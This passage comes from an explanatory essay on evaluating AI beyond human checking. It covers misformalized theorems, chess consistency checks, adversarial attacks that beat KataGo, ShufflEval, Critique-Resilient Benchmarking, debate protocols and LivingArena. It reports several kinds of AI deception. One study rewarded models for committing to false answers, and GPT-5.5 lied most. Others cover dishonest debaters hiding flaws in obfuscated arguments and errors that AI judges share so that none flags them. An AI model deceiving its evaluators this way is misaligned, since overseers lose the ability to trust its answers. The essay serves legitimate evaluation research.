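Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 statements with proven faults, and neither prover solved any. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, correcting statements that were weaker than intended lowered the scores. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

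Open problems need even more care, because nobody has a known solution to compare with the formal version. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have so far fixed 291 faulty statements in a collection that now has 7,559. People review every new statement and often prove simple consequences of its definitions to see whether the definitions behave as expected. AI provers also try to prove and disprove the statements. When one unexpectedly succeeds, the statement is usually faulty.

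The exceptions can be hard to classify. An AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a misformalization, because the version was weaker than Erdős had intended and had a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* counts it as a success, noting that the proof didn't use the statement's unintended extra assumption. No kernel could settle this disagreement, because it is about what Erdős meant.

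Sometimes the Lean code contains no attempt to prove the advertised theorem. Xena reports this for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with code. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

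### Statements too long to read

It is reasonable to ask people to understand a statement as short as Fermat's Last Theorem. Some statements are much longer, because they depend on definitions that Lean's human-checked library doesn't yet contain. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, needs more than 10,000 extra lines.

The company Axiom has used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

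According to Xena, the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If one of the 26 definitions described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it. Some mistakes would still get through, such as an unnecessary extra entry in the list.

This reasoning depends on mathematicians having already proved the classification by hand. They know what the correct list contains and that leaving out a group would make the theorem false. If an AI system stated and proved a new theorem using thousands of lines of unfamiliar definitions, a successful check would still show that the formal statement followed from those definitions. But people would have no earlier theorem to compare the statement with, and might not know what the system had proved.

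## Chess judgements beyond human ability, checked for contradictions

Chess has a success condition that a child can understand, whereas a formal theorem can have one that nobody has read in full. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, so a program can count a chess engine's wins even when no grandmaster can explain the engine's moves.

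It is much harder to tell whether an engine is right about a single position in the middle of a game. The best engines play far better than people, so a human expert's opinion can't be used to check their judgements. Exact answers are known only for positions with few pieces, which computers have solved.

### Solving endgames backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces and the result of each under perfect play. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It finds every position in which Black is checkmated, then every position in which White can give checkmate on the next move, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to one of those. It continues in this way until it finds no new positions, then does the same for Black's wins. Every remaining position is a draw.

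A king and queen can face a lone king in about 37,000 ways, not counting rotations and reflections of the board. Each extra piece multiplies the number by about 60. Complete tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including about 424 trillion with exactly seven. In the longest forced win among them, White needs 549 moves to checkmate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands some shorter wins, of more than 200 moves, no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

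People can still trust these results. A separate program compares each entry with the entries one move later. If an entry lists a checkmate for White in ten moves, White must have a move after which every reply by Black leads to a checkmate in nine or fewer. The entries for checkmate in one are right because they lead to actual checkmates, the entries for checkmate in two are right because they lead to entries for checkmate in one, and so on up to 549. Consistent entries must be correct because the check covers every position and starts from checkmates, which the rules define.

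A tablebase's answers still depend on which rules its builder used. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases ignore this rule, so they list some wins that a player could not force in a tournament.

### Looking for contradictions

No tablebase covers a typical middle-game position, so engines have to estimate how good it is, and nobody can look up whether the estimate is right. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, scores each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

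Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions instead. The evaluator picks related questions whose correct answers must stand in a known relation, even though the answers themselves are unknown. In symbols,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

where $P$ is a relation between the inputs $x_i$, and $Q$ is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers $y_i$. If the inputs satisfy $P$ but the system's answers violate $Q$, at least one answer is wrong. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

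Chess has many such relations. Suppose it is White's turn, and White has a queen on d1 and a king on g1, among other pieces. If you flip the board from top to bottom and swap the colours, Black has a queen on d8 and a king on g8, and it is Black's turn. The player to move faces the same problem in both positions, so the two correct scores must be equal. If an engine gives 0.6 for one position and 0.1 for the other, a beginner can tell, without knowing who is winning, that at least one score is off by 0.25 or more.

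Fluri and colleagues ran this check and three others on Leela. One rotated or reflected boards that had no pawns, which doesn't affect the result if castling is impossible. The others compared the scores before and after a move, allowing for the change of turn. The move was either the only legal one or the one that Leela itself recommended. The table gives the share of positions in which the scores differed by more than each amount:

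| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

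These percentages depend on how hard the evaluator looks for contradictions, so they are not error rates. When Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions with an evolutionary algorithm instead of random positions, they found up to nine times as many large ones. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced its failures on recommended moves by a factor of only about three to seven.

Engines that play about equally well can contradict themselves at different rates, so the percentages don't measure playing strength. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of another engine, Stockfish, until each played about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network gave mirrored positions scores that differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the version with handwritten evaluation rules.

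The same method works in worlds that nobody understands. In the 256-state world, an agent might estimate the fewest button presses it needs to reach state 173. If one press leads from state A to state B, the correct number for A is at most one more than the correct number for B. An agent that estimates 12 for A and 5 for B must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. The evaluator can tell this without seeing the hidden tables.

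### Forecasts and legal decisions

Few systems outside games were superhuman in 2023, so Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on questions whose correct answers were unavailable for other reasons. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast distant events and measured each contradiction on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often it exceeded 0.2:

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
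| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced failures on the first check to 2.9%. But failures on rewording rose to 17.3%, so fixing one kind of contradiction did not make the model more consistent in general.

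In a legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact that most influenced the model reversed half of its findings of no violation.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, provided that the correct answers really are related in the way the check assumes. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand, but they acknowledge that some pairs might describe slightly different events. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong.

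Finding no contradictions proves much less. An engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks and be useless. A forecaster could invent one detailed story about the future, then assign 100% to every event that happens in it and 0% to every event that doesn't. These forecasts would obey every law of probability, but most of them could still be wrong. Tablebases don't have this problem because their entries must also agree with actual checkmates.

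Consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy in practice. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks and a measure based on betting. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, someone could sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays a dollar if that party wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so they profit whatever happens.

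The researchers' measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee under a particular set of market rules. If the forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite probability $q$, the measure is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

which is 0 when the two add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give about 0.057, because small differences matter more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

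Paleka and colleagues compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The check on conditional probability predicted accuracy best. It tests whether the probability given to two events both happening equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

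The correlations may arise partly because better models are better at both avoiding contradictions and forecasting accurately. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Answering 50% to every question passes several of the checks, but it gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. They trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This removed 82–90% of the measured inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed all of the inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse, so the fully consistent forecasts were less accurate than the ones that remained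 slightly inconsistent.

How consistent a model seems also depends on the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handled simple relations well, such as events that can't both happen. But *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found substantial inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns. The inconsistency grew when the events had more complicated logical relations, and adding irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), two of seven leading models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average, while three had persistent contradictions.

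*Latent Coherence* also found that, within every model, answers with large inconsistencies tended to be inaccurate. The researchers could check this directly because most of the questions had exact known answers. An evaluator without an answer key could use inconsistency to decide which answers to distrust, but would miss wrong answers that are consistent.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

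A program with a long record of wins can still have serious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo. Amateur players can beat this opponent, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

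The opponent won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger of capture. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used as many as ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own by training new attackers. The table shows how often an attacker won when the defending program used 65,536 search steps per move:

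| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

These three attackers used variations on the ring. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, which is still enough for superhuman play.

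The defences usually enabled programs to beat the particular attacks they had trained against, and generally made new attacks harder to find. But Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring, while the programs did not learn a defence that worked against new versions of it.

The scoring was correct in all these games, because the rules of Go determine the winner. But wins against ordinary opponents don't show that a program has no gross weaknesses. Training an opponent to look for such weaknesses is a more demanding test, and it doesn't require the evaluator to understand the program's strategy. Rival models can similarly search for errors in written answers. Even if one opponent finds nothing, a better one may, as happened with the repaired versions of KataGo.

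### Testing a whale translator by shuffling

A program that translates whale calls into English is harder to test than a Go program, because no rule determines whether a translation is right and nobody has a correct one to compare it with. The English may be fluent but made up. Researchers could play sounds to whales and watch how they respond, but this can harm the whales. For example, sperm whales broke off their feeding dives when they heard killer whale calls.

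*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes ShufflEval, a test that uses only a translator's English output. The translator translates each turn of a conversation separately. A language model then compares the translated conversation with a shuffled version and chooses the one that makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which it chooses the original order, so guessing gives 0.5.

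In their imaginary example, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive soon. The mother replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago. The young whale objects that it was fifty, and the mother agrees to dive after ten more. The objection makes no sense before the mother's reply, so the original order is easy to recognise. A translator that invents each turn without seeing the others would be unlikely to produce a coherent conversation.

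Failing a consistency check is strong evidence and passing one is weak evidence, but the reverse is true of ShufflEval. A score reliably above 0.5 suggests that the translator has preserved something real about the conversation, while a score of 0.5 may mean only that the order doesn't matter. For example, if cows mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translation will make as much sense shuffled.

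Paradise and colleagues tested the method on languages for which they had English versions to compare with. Fifteen language models translated Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little training data, and most of the models also translated texts in ten languages that GPT-5 had invented. The table shows how closely ShufflEval's scores matched scores based on the English versions:

| Correlation across | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
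|---|---|---|
| Translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. This may be partly because the English articles were not exact translations. But the low correlation suggests that the method is better at ranking translators over many texts than at judging a single translation.

None of the experiments involved animals. The translators of the invented languages also received a description of the language, which nobody can provide for whales. The method requires recordings that divide into parts with separate meanings, and a judge trained on human writing may not recognise what makes a whale conversation coherent.

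A translator can also score well without conveying the meaning. Paradise and colleagues describe one that translates only the numbers at the start of each segment, which would reveal their order perfectly. People would spot this by reading the output, but a consistent mistranslation would be harder to notice. Suppose a translator always turned "dive" into "nap" and "surfaced" into "woke up". The mother would then say they woke up only ten breaths ago, and the conversation would make just as much sense in its original order.

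*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) gives a reason to expect that such mistakes will eventually be found. Over many passages, a wrong translator should produce statements that don't fit together, such as whales catching squid during a nap. However, ShufflEval compares only the order of statements, so it would miss this error, which is equally implausible in any order. Paradise and colleagues suggest combining ShufflEval with other tests and, where it is inadequate, with observations such as the animals' location and feeding. For example, a depth sensor on the young whale would show that the supposed nap was a dive.

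## Critique-Resilient Benchmarking: models set questions and people settle disputes

A contradiction can show that an answer is wrong even when nobody knows the right one. Marro and colleagues built Critique-Resilient Benchmarking on this idea. AI models write the questions, answer them and look for errors in one another's answers. People rule only on the alleged errors that the models can't agree on. Marro and colleagues compare this to a courtroom, where a claim stands because no challenger has refuted it.

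### Four ways for an ordinary benchmark to fail

Marro and colleagues designed the method for their "post-comprehension regime", where people fail at one or more of four jobs: writing hard questions, confirming reference answers, judging whole solutions, and telling hard questions from faulty ones. Writing questions already takes a lot of work. A useful question must be too hard for the best models, have a definite answer, and take a reasonable amount of effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly needed months to write a few hundred problems for the FrontierMath benchmark.

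Answer keys can be wrong even when experts can still solve the problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and found faults in 21. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on the original 70 challenges and 87.5% on a corrected set of 54. The sets and the reference answers differ, so the faults may not explain the whole increase. The specialists repaired 19 of the 21 faulty challenges, but they had to solve the problems themselves, which nobody could do in the post-comprehension regime.

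### Replacing the answer key

Marro and colleagues replace the answer key with "critique-resilient correctness". An answer counts as correct if no critic produces concrete evidence of an error that a verifier upholds. The verifier, a person or a model with limited time, can uphold a critic's claim, reject it or leave it unresolved. The definition assumes that verifiers never uphold a false claim, but real verifiers can only approximate this.

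Critics can make three kinds of claim. For incorrectness, they identify a specific error, such as a step that doesn't follow. For ill-posedness, they claim that the question is faulty, for example because two readings of it give different answers. For obscurity, they claim that the answer omits or blurs something important, so nobody can check it in the time available.

Obscurity claims stop a model from hiding a mistake in an unreadable argument, but they also make a correct answer lose if the judges can't follow it. A high score therefore requires answers that are correct and that others can check. If a model had submitted something as long as the Riemann proof in ordinary prose, an obscurity claim would probably have succeeded.

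### One question from start to finish

A model writes a question and its own answer, and every other model looks for errors in both. A single upheld criticism removes the question. This stops a model from setting a question it can't answer, unless all the others miss its mistake.

One question is about operators, which can stretch a space by different factors, called eigenvalues, in different directions. The task is to prove that the eigenvalues of a certain kind of operator shrink towards zero, give the condition for the sum of their squares to be finite, and explain why that condition matters.

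Another model answered, and the model that wrote the question then checked the answer for errors. It accepted the first two parts but objected to the third, which called the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues the "trace norm". That quantity is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, while the trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. If the only nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7. Anyone can confirm the mistake by looking up the two definitions, without reading the proofs.

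If the author had accepted the whole answer, it would have stood without a vote. Because the author objected, the two models could debate for up to five turns each, and the answerer conceded. The other six models then voted. Five upheld the criticism, but GPT-3.5 voted for the answerer, even though it wrote that the concession showed the criticism to be valid. A unanimous vote would have settled the matter. Since the vote was split, the claim went to a person, who had to decide only whether the alleged error was real.

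### From verdicts to a ranking

Each contest ends in a win for the answerer if the answer survives and for the question's author if it does not. If judges uphold a claim that the question is ill-posed, or can't resolve the dispute, the contest doesn't count. Marro and colleagues turn the wins into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates players' strengths from the results of their games:

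$$\Pr(\text{answer survives}) = \sigma(\beta - \theta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the answering model and $\theta$ is the difficulty of the question. If a question has a difficulty of 1, an answer from a model with a strength of 2 survives with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The probability is 0.5 for a model with a strength of 1 and about 0.27 for one with a strength of 0. It depends only on $\beta - \theta$, so adding 5 to every strength and difficulty would change nothing.

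A computer finds the strengths and difficulties that best fit the results, with a mild preference for values near zero, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard. Each question's difficulty is the sum of $\alpha$, its author's general strength as a question-setter, and $\delta$, an adjustment for that particular question. For example, an author strength of 1.5 and a question adjustment of −0.5 give a difficulty of 1.

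Marro and colleagues considered giving each model a separate score for finding errors, but the results aren't enough to estimate one. An answer may stand because the question was easy or because the model that wrote the question missed a mistake, and the recorded result is the same. This also affects the difficulty estimates. If most models make the same mistake on a hard question and the model that wrote it misses the mistake, those models all win and the question looks easy.

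### Eight models and 44 fields of mathematics

For the experiment, eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics. This gave 352 questions. The seven other models were due to answer each one, for a total of 2,464 possible answers. Most of these never led to a dispute:

| Stage | Answers |
|---|---|
| Possible answers to all 352 questions | 2,464 |
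| The question passed the initial check (271 questions) | 1,897 |
| The model offered an answer | 1,819 |
| The question's author challenged it | 618 |
| The challenge succeeded | 593 |

The four strongest models produced a valid question in every field within five attempts, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. People ruled on just 44 of the challenges to answers. Including earlier trials and disputes about questions, they ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. Everyone who ruled had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

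The scores predict new results well. Scores that Marro and colleagues estimated from some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answer would survive.

The ranking of the answerers also agreed with the models' results on three mathematics contests from 2025, with correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82. High correlations are easier to get here because the eight models form two groups. Four scored at least 82% on every contest, and the other four never exceeded 28%. A ranking that put the strong group first and ordered the models at random within each group would have an average correlation of about 0.76. Marro and colleagues calculated their figures from resampled data, which probably lowers them somewhat, but most of the agreement still comes from telling strong models from weak ones.

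The contests also have answer keys, so they can validate the method only where people can still mark the answers. The models' questions don't seem to go far beyond what people can mark. GPT-3.5's sample question is a textbook exercise about the polynomial x² − 4. GPT-5.2's is about a map that stretches a doughnut-shaped surface and wraps it back onto itself, a standard example in graduate courses.

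### Whether weak judges can mark strong models

Marro and colleagues had no superhuman models to test, so they used weak models to stand in for people. When each of the eight models in turn replaced the human judges, the ranking of the answerers barely changed. Its correlation with the original ranking was 1 for three replacements, including GPT-3.5, and 0.976 for the other five. With eight models, 0.976 means that two adjacent models swapped places. On their website, Marro and colleagues infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

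The experiment is weak evidence for this inference. People settled only 44 challenges, so replacing their decisions could change at most about 2% of the 1,897 results. Even deciding those cases by coin toss might have left the ranking nearly unchanged.

Marro and colleagues offer further evidence, using the much stronger GPT-5.4 as a reference. GPT-5.4 rated only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers as correct, but it agreed with GPT-3.5's verdicts on 95.3% of critiques. However, almost all of the 618 challenges were justified, so a judge that upheld every one without reading it would have matched the final result 96% of the time. A better test would include many plausible but false criticisms and measure how often a weak judge rejects them.

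The judges were also instructed to treat an answerer's concession as confirmation that the criticism was right. This makes judging easy when answerers are candid, but a model that concedes too readily can lose with a correct answer, and a model trained to win would have a reason never to concede.

GPT-3.5 may also be a poor stand-in for a human judge of future models. Its training text probably included the definition of a trace norm many times, even if the model could not have written the proofs. A person judging a future model might face a disputed step that uses concepts no human has studied, and such a step could be impossible to judge even if it were only one line long. Marro and colleagues accept that if people can no longer check even narrow claims, evaluation will need a fundamentally different approach.

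### Errors that every critic shares

A mistake that all the models make leads to no challenge and no split vote, so it never reaches a person. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple version of this problem, in which two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share $p$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept a share

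$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims, and the second model would catch 80% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would accept 8.8%, and the second model would catch only 56% of the first one's mistakes.

Choosing critics from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models by reading their judgements from their internal states. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% against 9.8%), and it was slightly higher with a different method of reading the judgements.

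Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more highly correlated errors. A different kind of judge may not solve it either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models made many of the same mistakes as language models.

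This is a serious problem for Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, in which unanimous votes by six models settled more than 90% of challenges. Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each pair was wrong. The rate was at least 14.5% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 but no more than 0.4% for pairs of the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors will be missed as models improve. But shared errors would produce the same pattern, because two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers.

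People could catch errors that the models shared only if they judged independently of the models. In the experiment, however, they could use any tool, including language models, and their screen showed the AI judges' votes and reasons. Difficult claims may be impossible to check without such help, but people could at least record an initial verdict before seeing any model's assessment.

Marro and colleagues reply that their definition explicitly makes correctness relative to the available critics. If better critics appear, an evaluator can run them on the same questions and update the scores. This is an advantage over a fixed answer key, but it helps only if the new critics can find errors that the old ones missed. An evaluator could also plant errors in sound answers and measure how often the critics miss them, at least for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

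### When an error leaves no small witness

The method works only where someone can demonstrate an error briefly. Marro and colleagues therefore recommend it for fields such as mathematics and programming, and warn against extending it to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis without further evidence. For example, a critic can't refute a claim that the inhabitants of the 256-state world are well off until people agree on what "well off" means. Omissions are also difficult to demonstrate, because every sentence of a policy analysis may be true even though the analysis leaves out the most important consideration.

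Even in mathematics, a short witness may exist but be too hard to find. Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes. If the number has three prime factors, listing them would refute the claim at once, but critics may be unable to find them. A critic could object that the answer gives no reasons, but a model could avoid that objection by including the false claim in a long, plausible argument.

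### What debate theory guarantees

Researchers have studied such arguments since 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate such a debate with a large change to a computer program. One AI system claims that a function returns the wrong value. The author traces the calculation, and the critic disputes what one library call does. The dispute eventually narrows to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the program.

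The original proof that debate works assumed that both sides had unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into very hard subclaims. Both sides may then know that the argument has a flaw, but the honest one can't find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. It arose in real debates as well as in theory.

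Marro and colleagues cite a protocol called doubly-efficient debate as theoretical support for their method, because an honest debater can win it with limited computing power. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol requires debaters to write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge. This may be impossible for a solution beyond human understanding.

Newer protocols drop this requirement but restrict the kinds of argument that can win. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example in which a claim is true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of Alice's supporting papers at random and finds a false one with a probability of at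 least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Otherwise, the paper Bob picked becomes the next claim, and Alice breaks it down in the same way. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of picking correctly at each of three levels, his chance of reaching a false claim is 1/64. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking everything could mean going through about 970,000 (99³) claims.

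This guarantee assumes that the question breaks into subclaims in a way everyone accepts, and that the human judge is always right about the last one. It also offers little help with mathematical proofs, because a proof normally fails if any step is false. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, checking a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Critics therefore have to recognise the suspicious step, and debate theory doesn't show that they can.

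Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of how they had defined a stable argument. Three of them found and fixed the error.

### LivingArena

In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a model writes its questions without information about which model will answer them. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the questioner look for a particular opponent's weaknesses. Over ten rounds, the questioner receives the opponent's results on its earlier questions and can return to subjects on which the opponent did badly. With each question, it must supply a reference answer and a way to verify that answer. Three non-competing models check this material, and the opponent receives the question only if all three approve. The same three models then grade the opponent's answer by majority vote.

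A valid question that the opponent gets wrong usually earns the questioner a point, with less credit for repeatedly exploiting the same subject. A rejected question costs it a point. Ten models played 3,600 rounds, and skill at answering did not guarantee skill at asking:

| Model | Correct answers | Questions that exposed an error | Questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 23.1% | 9.7% |
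| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.6% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 4.4% | 30.0% |

Some rejected questions came with calculations that contradicted the reference answer. In other cases, the questioner identified a flaw while checking its work but did not change the question.

The weaknesses the models found seem to be more than bad luck on single questions. After an opponent had failed in a subject, it failed 18.3% of new questions from other models in that subject, compared with 3.6% in subjects where it had not failed before. However, the same three judges graded every answer, so if they shared a misconception about a subject, an opponent that was right would also appear to fail repeatedly.

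Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share errors and that experts have not yet systematically audited the results. Shared errors may be a worse problem in LivingArena than in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, because LivingArena goes back to using an answer key. If the questioner and the judges all accept a wrong reference answer, a better model loses for giving the right one and has no debate in which to defend it.

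LivingArena's overall ranking correlated at only 0.31 with MMLU-Pro, a conventional benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that LivingArena measures something different. That may be true, since LivingArena rewards good questions as well as good answers. But with only ten models, the low correlation could also reflect chance or faulty judging.

*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* argues against using AI judges at all, because they must be at least as capable as the models they assess. It proposes instead that a model set a question, commit to an answer, and receive a higher reward when the other models disagree about that answer. This created an incentive to lie. Questions whose committed answers were false received 2.4 times the reward of honest ones, and GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, was also the least honest questioner.

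### Exams that an AI writes for people

An evaluator could also have models test people instead of one another. The essay *Measuring ASI* proposes this as a way to recognise artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more intelligent than people. The AI must write questions that human experts can't answer, even with existing tools. It must also have answers that people can understand and verify easily once they see them.

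An AI system could meet these three requirements without great intelligence by multiplying two huge primes and asking people to factor the product. An update to the essay a few days later therefore added a fourth requirement, that the system must be able to solve its own test without the answer key.

The essay's author tried the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are well behind today's best models. Gemini asked people to find a 20-word sentence it had written. The first letters of its words had to spell part of a quotation from Alan Turing, its letters had to be worth 204 points in Scrabble, and its characters' computer codes had to add up to 14,048. Other sentences might meet the same conditions, so the puzzle depends on knowing which one Gemini had in mind.

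Gemini's answer key was also wrong. Its sentence begins with a capital M (code 77), but Gemini counted it as a small m (code 109), so the correct total is 14,016. This is a good example of a witness, because anyone can confirm the error from a single letter without adding up the rest of the sentence.

Claude listed ten words that supposedly followed a secret rule. When it tried to state the rule, it found that the first word didn't fit, and admitted that it could not reliably serve as its own answer key. A separate critic would have helped in both cases.

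It is also hard to establish that people can't answer a question. An evaluator can show that a group of experts failed within a certain time, but another expert might succeed the next day. Famous open problems provide much better evidence, because generations of mathematicians have already tried to solve them.

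## The guarded-diamond thought experiment: when instruments report success

When an AI system settles an open problem in mathematics, a proof checker can examine the whole proof. But many goals concern the physical world, where the evaluator may have only instrument readings. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an extreme case they devised at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

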